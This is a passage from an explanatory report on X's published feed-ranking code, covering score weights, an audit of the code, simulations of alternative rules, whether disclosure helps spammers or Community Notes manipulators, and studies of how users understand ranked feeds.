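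The August release was by far the most informative. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", 2026) reports that X added a file with working score weights, and Pensler's *Auf GitHub* ("On GitHub") confirms that X published its system for filtering problematic posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could now run some of the systems, including the ranker. It is unclear whether that ranker is the full model used for live feeds. X also began to let people who post at least ten times a month download a file listing any labels it has put on their account or posts.

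### What the score weights reveal

With two sets of score weights, outsiders can work out how X's priorities changed between 2023 and 2026. Consider two posts with invented probabilities. Post A tends to draw replies, while Post B mostly draws likes. Twitter's revised weights of 2023 were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so the scores were:

A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.34

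B: 0.5 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.001 = 0.2135

In August 2026, X published a reply weight of 5. The table shows what happens if nothing else changes.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 2% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Post B | 30% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.2135 | 0.205 |

Post A loses half its score and drops below Post B, whose score hardly changes. The order reverses once the reply weight falls below about 6.8.

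Under the 2023 weights, a reply counts as much as 27 likes or 13.5 reposts. Some sources, including NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), equate a reply with 27 reposts, but that doesn't fit these weights.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's analysis of the August code, explains that the system multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular viewer will react that way. After the August release, many people also misread the weights by applying them to reactions a post had already received. They saw that a report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. But if the chance that a viewer will report the post is one in 10,000, the post loses only 0.0234 points, which a 5% chance of a like would more than make up for.

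Published score weights also let outsiders check what executives say. On 18 August, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to a study that found X's algorithm favoured ragebait, meaning posts that make people angry. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he said the prediction of replies had been the largest cause, so X had given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts the month before. In the published code, X adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is not itself a reply or repost. This raises the weight to 20, which is four times the normal weight, not fifteen times. If Post A came from such a friend, it would score 0.47 and easily beat Post B again.

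Bier also said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Readers can't verify this from the code, because they don't have the predictions or the posts. Engadget's writer had not noticed such a change in their own feed.

People can debate other rules in the August code without knowing any probabilities. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that posts from strangers keep only 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. Posts from followed accounts skip 26 of the checks that X applies to strangers' posts, because X accepts more false alarms when it recommends something a user didn't ask for. This makes it harder to say that X has "shadowbanned" an account, since the same post may disappear from strangers' feeds while followers still see it.

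X also included a filter that keeps certain posts about Brazil's 2026 elections out of recommendations, and quoted the relevant law in a comment above it. This is one of the most useful disclosures for people worried about government influence over feeds, because they can read both what the law requires and how X chose to carry it out. They still can't tell whether X applies other government demands through systems it hasn't published.

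### Auditing the code of September 2025

Bekavac and Mayer examined how much of a whole feed an outsider can check. They audited the older repository after its September 2025 update, so their findings don't cover the rewritten system of 2026. They chose it because X's help pages still referred to it and they had started before the new repository appeared. Someone who follows X's help pages may therefore read code that X has replaced.

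The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so the researchers worked backwards from the finished feed. They first used X's public statements to choose which parts to examine, such as Grok and paid verification. Then they started from the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each of those parts. They set aside anything unconnected to that code and traced the remaining inputs to their sources. When a connection led outside the release, they recorded a dead end. They used Anthropic's Claude to help with the tracing but checked every claim about the code themselves.

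They sorted what they found into four levels of inspectability:

| Level | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The formula that puts an author's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II. Dependent on settings | The rule, but not the numbers X uses | The discount on posts from strangers, which is 0.75 unless X sets another value |
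| III. Interface only | That the feed asks another system for a result, but not how that system produces it | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra distribution |

To show how these levels combine, Bekavac and Mayer traced how a paying subscriber's reply reaches someone who doesn't follow the author. The feed draws on about 35 sources of strangers' posts, and undisclosed settings determine which ones run. A public rule requires the reply to be less than 48 hours old. A model then predicts 15 possible reactions, and X combines the predictions using score weights, but neither the model nor the weights are in the released code. The default settings multiply the score by 0.75 because the reply comes from a stranger and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, for a combined factor of 0.5625.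 An outsider can describe nearly every step but can't calculate the score.

The audit found 13 dead ends in code that the feed could reach:

| Missing components | Number | What outsiders can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| The main ranking model and an alternative one | 2 | How the system predicts reactions |
| Details of the interest and reputation scores | 2 | How much these scores affect ranking |
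| Grok's labelling system, label definitions and topic codes | 3 | How a post becomes "spam" or "low quality" |
| The selection of evergreen posts and videos | 2 | Who or what chooses them, and by which criteria |
| The source of the verification badges that are not blue | 1 | How X assigns them |
| The product behind the feed's video carousel | 1 | How X selects and ranks the videos |
| The values of 30 score weights | 1 | Which reactions X rewards |
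| The on/off switches for Grok and other parts | 1 | Which parts run at all |

All 30 score weights have a default value of 0.0 in the code. With those values every post would score zero, so X must load the real ones from somewhere else. Most of the permitted ranges run from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader can't tell from them whether a reaction helps or hurts a post. The range for reports ends at zero, so a report can't raise a post's score.

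Unused code was a different problem, because it can mislead readers about what the system does now. Each update had left older code in place, including three pipelines (sequences of steps that build part of the feed) from 2023 that the new feed never ran. Those files contained 36 references to settings that no longer existed in the repository. Some belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, which would be newsworthy if X still used them. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have reported false findings if they had not checked which code the feed could run.

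The audit also found that Grok can label a post's political leaning, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for measurement, and it doesn't affect recommendations. The audit found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can also record, under a user's ID, how many posts of each leaning that user receives. This logging is off by default, and outsiders can't determine whether X has turned it on or what X does with the records.

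This is probably the best example of what a code audit can add to other methods. Researchers who only watch feeds can measure a political tilt, as Gauthier and colleagues did, but they cannot discover a hidden label that does not change the feed. Code can also help them look for the source of a tilt, such as the choice of candidate posts, the score weights or a special channel for selected content. The audit covered only the published code, not the running system, so it could not on its own establish how any of these mechanisms affected what people saw.

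Bekavac and Mayer ask for four things that would make such audits more useful:

- documentation for Grok's part in the feed, including its instructions, its training objectives and its accuracy for each label
- the values X actually uses for score weights and switches, including those in its experiments
- a list of the code that each product really uses, with unused code removed or marked
- new versions of the public code whenever X changes the running system

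X's August 2026 release met much of the second request, though for the newer system, not the one they audited. Frequent updates since then have helped with the last one. But Mick notes that one switch in the final ranking step was still missing in December, so he could only guess whether a new penalty was in force.

### Does X still favour paying subscribers?

The blue checkmark used to mean that Twitter considered an account authentic and notable. Under Musk, anyone can get one by buying a Premium subscription. He had announced that subscribers would get priority, and the 2023 code let people find out how much.

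In the March 2023 version, Twitter by default multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by 4 in followers' feeds and by 2 in everyone else's. If a subscriber had written Post B, its score in a stranger's feed would have risen from 0.2135 to 0.427, above Post A's 0.34. Posts could usually reach a stranger only if someone in the stranger's network had liked the post or followed its author, but subscribers' posts were exempt from this requirement. The July 2023 version added smaller multipliers, 1.1 and 1.3, for creators eligible to sell subscriptions.

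Bekavac and Mayer report that these boosts had disappeared by September 2025 or remained only in unused code. But they found several other ways payment could still affect recommendations. The ranking model receives the author's blue-checkmark status as an input, so it may have learned to raise or lower subscribers' scores. The released code for push notifications still gets recommendations from an older service that puts subscribers' posts first by default. X also passes the reader's subscription status to the system that chooses ranking settings.

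The audit therefore shows that paid status was an input to the system, but not that it increased anyone's reach in 2025. X could settle much of the question by scoring the same posts twice, once with the author marked as a subscriber and once without. Bekavac and Mayer list this test among the evidence researchers should request.

The answer could have legal consequences. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in 2023 that American regulators might require Twitter to label the boosted posts as advertisements if the boost counted as paid promotion. The consumer organisation BEUC has since made a similar argument in Europe. X's checkmark has already contributed to a fine there, though for misleading users and not for its role in ranking.

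### A simulation of X's scoring rule

Li and Gao used the published formula to ask what would happen if X changed one part of its ranking and kept the rest. They were interested in what they call "engagement fungibility". Because the score is a weighted sum, a high chance of one reaction can make up for a low chance of another. With the 2023 weights, a 27% chance of a like adds as much to a post's score as a 1% chance of a reply.

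They class likes and reposts as instant reactions and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. They argue that unreliable sources depend more on instant reactions, so a formula that treats the two as interchangeable gives those sources more exposure than one that also requires some thoughtful responses. Their collection of 40.3 million tweets about the 2024 US election gives this some support. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of combined replies, reposts and quotes on tweets that linked to known unreliable websites, compared with 46.4% on tweets that linked to mainstream news.

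Li and Gao then built a small ranking model with the type of neural network that Twitter had described in 2023. They used the published score weights for replies, reposts and likes, and chose a weight of 2 for quotes, which had no published value. They simulated the spread of 2,500 tweets from each group under the normal formula and several alternatives. The most effective alternative was

S′ = S · σ((R − θ) / s)

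where S is the normal score and R is the part of it that comes from predicted replies and quotes. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, θ is a threshold set by the platform, and s determines how gradual the change is. With θ = 1 and s = 0.5, a post with R = 0 keeps only 12% of its score, a post with R = 1 keeps half, and a post with R = 3 keeps 98%.

This rule reduced the unreliable sources' share of exposure by about 5% at a threshold of 1 and 8% at a threshold of 2. Changing the score weights worked less well. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and 74.3% of them shifted exposure towards the unreliable sources. No combination achieved 80% of the new rule's effect.

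They also tested the score weights from August 2026, which give replies and quotes a weight of 5 each. These weights had no clear effect on how much exposure the unreliable sources got. Although Posts A and B can swap places under them, the order of the simulated tweets barely changed, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old and new rankings.

The simulation doesn't establish that X showed people more misinformation than mainstream news, although the paper's title asks why misinformation spreads faster. In X's own figures for 18,884 of the labelled tweets, the ones linking to unreliable sources received on average a third as many impressions as the others. The paper's finding is that they would have received even fewer under a different formula.

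Calling replies "thoughtful" is also questionable. Bier blamed ragebait on the prediction of replies, and Epstein and colleagues suspect that people often reply to posts they object to. A rule that requires replies could therefore favour posts that start fights. It might not, because angry language in Li and Gao's collection was associated with slightly more reposts and fewer replies. However, they don't report whether hostile posts gained exposure under their rule.

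The rule also does not detect falsehoods. When Li and Gao looked at individual claims instead of sources, the rule demoted misleading tweets slightly less than other tweets. Adding a small penalty from a text classifier corrected this, but they trained the classifier on only 400 tweets and present it as a proof of concept.

The simulation also depended on substitutes for what Twitter had withheld. Li and Gao's model predicted four reactions using 18 pieces of information about each tweet and its author, while Twitter's model used several thousand. The general result held under many changes to this set-up, including a different type of neural network closer to X's newer one. But they describe their system as a reconstruction, and it doesn't include how users or authors would adapt to a new formula. X could test the rule on real feeds fairly easily, since it uses predictions the ranker already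 makes.

### Why language models make ranking code less informative

helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, compares the code of 2023 to a city built in layers over a decade, and that of 2026 to one model with a few pipes around it. The model has the same architecture as xAI's Grok chatbot, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

The newer code is shorter and easier to follow, but many decisions are now encoded in the trained model. In 2023 a reader could find the line that multiplied a subscriber's score by 4. Suppose a newer model receives the author's subscription status and learns from old data in which subscribers got many replies, partly because Twitter had boosted them. The model might then predict more replies to subscribers and rank their posts higher again, although no line of code would mention a boost. An outsider would have to run the trained model on posts matched except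 for the author's subscription status to detect this.

Language models also affect feeds when platforms use them to label posts. In the 2023 system, an outsider with access to the program that detected abusive posts could have studied how it classified them. The 2025 code receives labels such as "spam" or "slop" from Grok, but doesn't include their definitions. The names of labels reveal little about what they cover. Bekavac and Mayer point to files from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

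Even if X published Grok's instructions and model weights, an auditor would also need the set of labels X stored for a post to find out why it disappeared. A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so running Grok again might not reproduce those labels.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the January release was a "redacted" version of the algorithm. He worried that it misled people into thinking they could use it for auditing or oversight. He also said that even X's engineers understand less of the system as neural networks make more of its decisions. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, complained that X had released the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

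In 2023, Twitter was already using a neural network to predict each user's reactions. Lazzaroni therefore overstated one difference between the systems when he said that the older one ranked posts by how many likes, shares and replies they already had. The larger change is that the newer model learns which information matters, whereas engineers used to choose and design much of it.

Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may rank posts in a biased way regardless of the code around it. The training data is harder for X to release than the other missing material because it could expose users' private information. X could instead let approved researchers examine the data under supervision, or publish the results of tests for particular biases.

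When X published the January release, Musk called the algorithm "dumb" and said it needed "massive improvements". He defended the release by saying that people could at least watch X struggle to improve the algorithm, and that "No other social media companies do this." Engadget agreed that X was the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation algorithm. Musk's comparison with rivals such as Meta and TikTok is fair, but being more open than they are doesn't make X's feed possible to audit.

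The August release addressed part of the criticism by including the score weights that X had withheld in January "for security reasons". It also showed that people at X still set about 60 score weights and several later adjustments, which qualifies X's claim to have removed most hand-written rules. Outsiders can now read and criticise those choices, but they still can't see what the trained model has learned from users' behaviour, which determines the predictions that the score weights multiply.

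## Does publishing ranking code help manipulators?

Platforms' main objection to publishing ranking rules is that people who know what a rule rewards will produce more of it, even if their posts are bad. Even in its most open release, in August 2026, X left out the files containing the instructions that its code for catching spam replies gives to a language model. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) cites a comment in the code where X gives its reason, which was to make the system harder to game. In 2023, Twitter withheld the training code for most of its detectors of rule-breaking posts for the same reason.

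Publishing ranking code could plausibly help manipulators, but how much it helps depends on how hard the ranking signals are to fake and how easily manipulators could discover the rules without the code.

### A spammer and a known threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players. One publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other reads it and can pay to look more acceptable. In the paper's example, a school predicts applicants' success from the number of books in their homes, and parents who learn this can fill an attic with books nobody reads. In the model, people pay to change their appearance only if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs.

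Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform hides replies from accounts with fewer than 100 followers. Fake followers cost 10 cents each, and getting past the filter is worth $5 to a spammer. A spammer with x followers will buy the rest if

0.10 × (100 − x) < 5

The published threshold of 100 followers stops only spammers with 50 or fewer. The platform could raise it to 150, which would again stop spammers with up to 100. But an honest user with 120 followers would then have to find 30 more or have their replies hidden.

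Hardt and colleagues show how to calculate a nearly optimal rule when costs are simple, as with the price of extra books. For arbitrary costs, the calculation can take any computer too long to be practical. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when spammers did only a little gaming and the cost estimates were wrong.

Keeping the threshold secret would stop some spammers. A spammer with 60 followers who knows that the threshold is 100 can buy 40 more for $4 and gain $5. If she knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 61 to 260, each follower she buys costs 10 cents and adds a 1 in 200 chance of gaining the $5. That chance is worth only 2.5 cents, so she gives up.

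A business with 1,000 such accounts can afford to experiment. It can buy followers for a test account, see whether the filter hides its replies, and halve the range of possible thresholds each time. Eight tests are enough, and at no more than $20 each they cost at most $160. The business then makes $1 per account, for a profit of at least $840. It could skip the tests if an employee sold it the threshold. Real filters are noisier and change more often, so experiments would cost more, but large operations would still have an advantage over small ones.

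Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" for these reasons, though they accept that some classifiers may need it. Secrecy can even make a platform's decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error that comes from hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming, and gives a condition under which it is positive. In the example, an honest user with 120 followers might have gained 30 more if the platform had disclosed the threshold of 150.

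### What a platform can safely disclose

Disclosing a ranking signal is least risky when the signal is hard to fake. A spammer can easily buy followers but can't remove the malicious link from a message meant to spread it. The table applies this idea to the kinds of information a platform might publish.

| Information | Value to the public | Value to a manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| The feed's objectives | Lets people judge what the platform is trying to achieve | Very little |
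| The types of reaction that count | Helps explain why some posts spread | Little, since most are easy to guess |
| Who can change rules or grant exemptions | Identifies who is responsible | Very little |
| Score weights | Reveal which reactions the platform values most | Some: they suggest which reactions to ask for or buy |
| Spam thresholds | Let people check whether enforcement is fair | High: an account can stay just on the right side |
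| Detection features and instructions | Explain why a post received a label | High: a spammer can change whatever gives them away |

Narayanan argues on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site that platforms should always disclose which signals they use and how they define engagement.

In August, X withheld its instructions for detecting spam replies, but Onyx Digital Intelligence found that it published the cases in which the detector doesn't run. The detector ignores replies under posts by people with fewer than 1,000 followers, so spammers can learn where to post without being detected, though to small audiences. It also skips replies from accounts with the grey badge that X gives to governments and international organisations. Few spammers could get that badge, and citizens have a good reason to know about the exemption, so publishing it was clearly worthwhile.

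### Manipulation before and after publication

No study seems to isolate the effect of publishing ranking code on manipulation. Soon after Twitter's 2023 release, Narayanan wrote that it was too early to tell whether it would help manipulators. He added that platforms can detect gaming and adjust their algorithms to resist it, but that this would be harder for Twitter because it had lost so many engineers.

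The best-documented case from that time is a vulnerability listed on 3 April 2023, three days after the release. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, groups of accounts had unfollowed, muted, blocked and reported their targets to lower the targets' reputation scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's version of the entry, rates the severity as high (7.5 out of 10). Twitter replied that it had deliberately let such signals affect ranking.

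The entry dates the attacks to March and April, and Twitter published the code on the last day of March, so the earliest attackers probably didn't need it. Publication may have helped later attackers, which would support the platforms' objection, but it also let outsiders see why the attacks worked.

People quickly published advice on how to use X's 2026 code releases. In January, VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) told businesses to have employees respond to announcements within ten minutes to "artificially spike the velocity signal". Engadget quoted Thickstun as saying that the January code couldn't support the tips for going viral that users were posting. Four days after the August release, which did include score weights, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) passed on a new set of tips. The advice is evidence that people want to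 exploit the code, but nobody has measured whether the advice works.

X has since acted against engagement bait, posts written mainly to provoke reactions. Mick reports that in November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. In December the system began checking the labels on the top 200 candidate posts for a feed, though the penalty may not be active yet.

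Reply bait was a problem on X before the August score weights came out. By January, X had stopped counting replies when calculating creators' pay, to break up "reply rings" whose members answered one another's posts for money. Creators could have learned that the feed favoured replies from their own results or from the weights Twitter published in 2023, so this history doesn't settle whether publishing ranking code helps manipulators.

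Another of X's rules could be a better test. Mick found code, currently switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. A post with 10 reposts and 100 likes would be over the limit, but buying 43 more likes would bring it under. If X turns the rule on, researchers could check whether unusually many posts start to fall just below the limit. To work out how much of the gaming came from publication, they would still need to compare it with a similar rule that X kept secret.

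Google's founders described their method of ranking search results by links in a 1998 paper, and website owners later built "link farms" to exploit it. Google keeps its current formula secret, but an industry makes its living by testing what ranks well. Secrecy hasn't stopped manipulation of search results. Nobody knows how much worse it would be if Google published the formula, because no search engine of similar size has done so.

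### How Community Notes works in public

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, is the best counterexample to the claim that a ranking system needs secrecy. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes. X publishes the scoring code and releases the ratings after 48 hours, so anyone can run the scoring themselves.

A note can't win simply by getting the most votes. The core of the system predicts each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

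r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be. The viewpoints of the rater and the note, fᵤ and fₙ, lie on a single scale that usually corresponds to political left and right. The system estimates these viewpoints from how people have rated other notes. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain. X publishes a note only if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several further checks.

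Suppose left-leaning raters are at −0.5 and right-leaning raters are at 0.5, and μ + iᵤ = 0.2 for every rater. The score is then roughly the midpoint between the two sides' approval, minus 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 35 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 70% |
| Approximate helpfulness score | 0.30 | 0.50 |

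Note A is more popular but fails, and another thousand left-leaning supporters would not help it. Note B can pass.

The system also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. Note B has 100 ratings, so its score falls only to 0.46, which is still high enough. With only 20 equally favourable ratings, its score would be 0.35, and it would need more ratings.

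This caution makes the system slow. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, and Laprevotte cites findings that roughly 80% of a post's engagement happens before a note appears. Laprevotte also identified older notes that needed only more ratings of the same quality, and 44.3% of them received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

The published notes seem to be accurate, at least on Covid vaccines, the subject researchers have checked most carefully. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about the vaccines to be accurate. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes reduce a post's views, reposts, likes and replies, with the largest effect when they appear early. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes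 one research team that first found that showing notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes can reduce engagement with the posts that carry them and still have little effect overall if most misleading posts don't get one in time.

### Can coordinated voters beat it?

Publishing ranking code can, in principle, help manipulators. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated a group whose accounts first built rating histories that made them appear to disagree, then all supported the same note. Among notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7% would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The figure was 7.0% when the accounts used only the range of viewpoints the researchers had shown attackers could imitate.

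Openness makes this attack cheaper, because the group can use the public code and data to predict how the system will score notes. Selvam and colleagues estimate that it costs about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to register the accounts. However, they tested only the core formula, and X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and checks whether a note depends too much on the most active raters.

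The researchers, four of whom work on Community Notes at xAI, also developed a defence that X has adopted. X asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note and blocks it if their verdict differs too much from the overall score. If X asked 1% of contributors, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to around $3,000. They would face this cost even if they knew exactly how the defence worked. As in the spam example, a platform can protect a public rule by making it expensive to satisfy dishonestly.

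Manipulators may find it easier to block notes than to promote them. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the system published none of them. X has roughly 1.5 million raters, so that would take about 180,000 accounts, but an attack on a few notes needs far fewer. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted.

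Laprevotte used the public data to design an additional rule that publishes a note if its support is at least as strong as that of five notes X published earlier. With this rule, the single account suppressed only 5.6% of its targets, but five accounts working together could promote 17.7% of theirs, up from 4.0%. X and its critics can now weigh the reduced suppression against the increased promotion.

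Outsiders can't do the same for Meta's version of Community Notes, which uses a similar method. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, wrote in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) that it couldn't analyse the programme's performance because data comparable to X's were not yet available. It advised Meta to leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of the expansion until data showed that the safeguards worked. The secrecy of Meta's system isn't evidence that it is more or less secure than X's.

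Community Notes is still an imperfect model for a feed. Notes can wait a day for ratings from both sides, while a feed has to rank a new post within seconds. X also can't ask a random panel about each of hundreds of millions of posts. It could survey random users about a sample of posts to check whether reactions are a good guide to quality. The survey answers would be harder to game than the reactions.

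### Trade secrets and privacy

Platforms also treat their ranking logic, score weights and experiments as trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a fairly weak objection to publishing code and score weights, since a competitor who copies them still has no users. Slashdot reports that X released its August code under a licence that lets competitors reuse it. The objection is stronger for a trained ranking model, which costs much more to develop. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't tell from a partial release whether commercial secrecy or security justifies a particular omission.

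Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' histories and models trained on them, but a score weight reveals nothing about any individual. Volunteers' ratings can also be sensitive. A government that could link a public rating history to a person would learn which official claims that person had helped to correct. The Oversight Board wants Meta to keep Community Notes out of repressive countries until the company can show that it protects contributors' privacy.

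## How does transparency of ranking affect users?

Most people who use X will never open its code, so publishing it helps them only if somebody turns it into something they can use. A platform can tell its users that an algorithm ranks their feed, explain how the ranking works, or let them change it. All three are called transparency, but their effects can be quite separate. Someone may know that the feed is ranked without knowing why a post appeared, or may switch to a chronological feed without understanding the algorithm it replaces. Published source code shows how a feed works, but only programmers can read it, and it gives users no way to change the feed.

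### Awareness that a feed is ranked

In 2015 many people did not know that Facebook chose what they saw. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender, race and income. They asked each person whether a public post by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) believed they saw everything their friends posted. When they missed something, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

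Some participants had drawn conclusions about their friendships. The paper's title quotes one who never saw a certain person's posts and assumed the two of them weren't close. Others thought friends whose posts Facebook had hidden never posted or had left the site.

Facebook users who knew about the ranking tended to be active ones, who posted, changed their settings or ran a page that showed them how many people each post reached. Most had worked it out by noticing that some friends appeared far more often than others. Long-time users were no more likely to know about it than newer ones.

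A sample of forty people from one part of Illinois can't establish how common this ignorance was. But *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) cites larger research that found fewer than half of users in Germany, the UK and the United States knew that algorithms curate their feeds. Awareness is probably higher now, because feeds are obviously full of posts from strangers.

Users may know that a feed is ranked without noticing how the ranking affects a particular choice. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people a simulated version of Reddit's popular page, with the same posts in randomly varied orders. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, yet participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or good they thought the posts were. It seems to have affected engagement by directing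 attention, and a notice saying "an algorithm ranks this feed" might do little to reduce that effect, though Chan and Saha did not test one.

### Understanding how it works

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) tested several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. All of them made participants more aware of how the system worked and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's choices were correct, sensible or consistent.

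To judge whether a feed makes good choices, people have to see what it left out. Eslami and colleagues built a tool, FeedVis, that showed participants everything their friends had posted over a period of up to a week, next to the posts Facebook had shown them. It also sorted friends into those whose posts Facebook rarely, sometimes or mostly showed.

When participants could then rearrange the results, they moved an average of 43% of their friends to a different group but only 17% of the posts they reviewed. So they disagreed with Facebook much more about which people mattered to them than about individual posts. Nobody could have learned this from the ranking code, because the disagreement depends on each user's own friends and posts.

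Researchers have found serious faults in platforms' explanations of why users see particular posts and advertisements. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, which found that TikTok's explanations were generic and did not apply to the user who received them. Facebook introduced a "why am I seeing this?" button for advertisements in 2017. According to Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, researchers tested the button by running their own advertising campaigns and found its answers frequently incomplete and sometimes misleading.

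A wrong explanation may be worse than none, since people who believe it stop looking for the real reason. *Behind the Feed* (2026), a classification of the notices and labels that platforms show users, points out that users often have little or no way to check them. Researchers could use published code to test the explanations, provided the release included the part of the system that produced them.

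Most people don't want an explanation of their feed most of the time. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) questioned Facebook users, who mainly wanted an explanation when they saw unfamiliar content. They also wanted to know what happened to their data. In *PILOT* (2025), a small study of tools for adjusting a feed, five participants said they would open an explanation only when something looked wrong. One said, "If I'm scrolling I'm not trying to do math." A short, accurate explanation attached to a surprising post would suit these people much better than a long document about the whole system, let alone a code repository.

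### Trust

More explanation does not always produce more trust. The best-known evidence comes from an online course rather than a feed. Students graded one another's essays, and an algorithm then adjusted the grades because some students mark more harshly than others. For *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to see their final grade alone, the grade with an explanation of the adjustment, or the grade with both the explanation and the individual marks behind it. The learners then answered questions that Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

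| What learners saw | Average trust when the grade was about as expected | Average trust when it was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade alone | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and an explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The grade, an explanation and the individual marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among disappointed learners, trust was 0.70 points higher with the explanation than with the grade alone, but when the individual marks were added, it fell below the grade-only level. Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not differ reliably between the three versions. Kizilcec suggests that the individual marks either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing grade.

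With six groups averaging 17 people each, the study is too small to prove that a middle amount of transparency is ideal, though people often cite it as proof. The explanation also gave learners the good news that the system corrected for harsh graders. If X told a disappointed user that it had multiplied paying subscribers' scores by 4, a multiplier Twitter used in 2023, the user might well trust the ranking less, with good reason.

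Higher trust alone is a poor measure of whether disclosure works, because a good disclosure would raise trust in a feed that deserves it and lower trust in one that doesn't. *Bonsai* (2025), which describes a tool for building personal feeds, cites earlier work in which transparency overwhelmed people, gave them misplaced trust or encouraged them to game the system. In *PILOT*, participants' trust depended on whether the feed visibly did what they had asked, not on how much the controls let them say. They could check that themselves, which makes it a better basis for trust than an explanation they can't verify.

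People may keep using a platform they don't trust. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers and their privacy and safety settings, describes one who did not fully trust Instagram but stayed because no better option seemed available. Another felt obliged to trust Google because it ran their email. A Facebook user in Eslami and colleagues' study made a comparison to being a mouse in an experiment and called this "the price I pay" for a free service. Explaining the ranking to such users may leave them just as resigned, unless they can also change it or leave the platform.

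### What people do once they know

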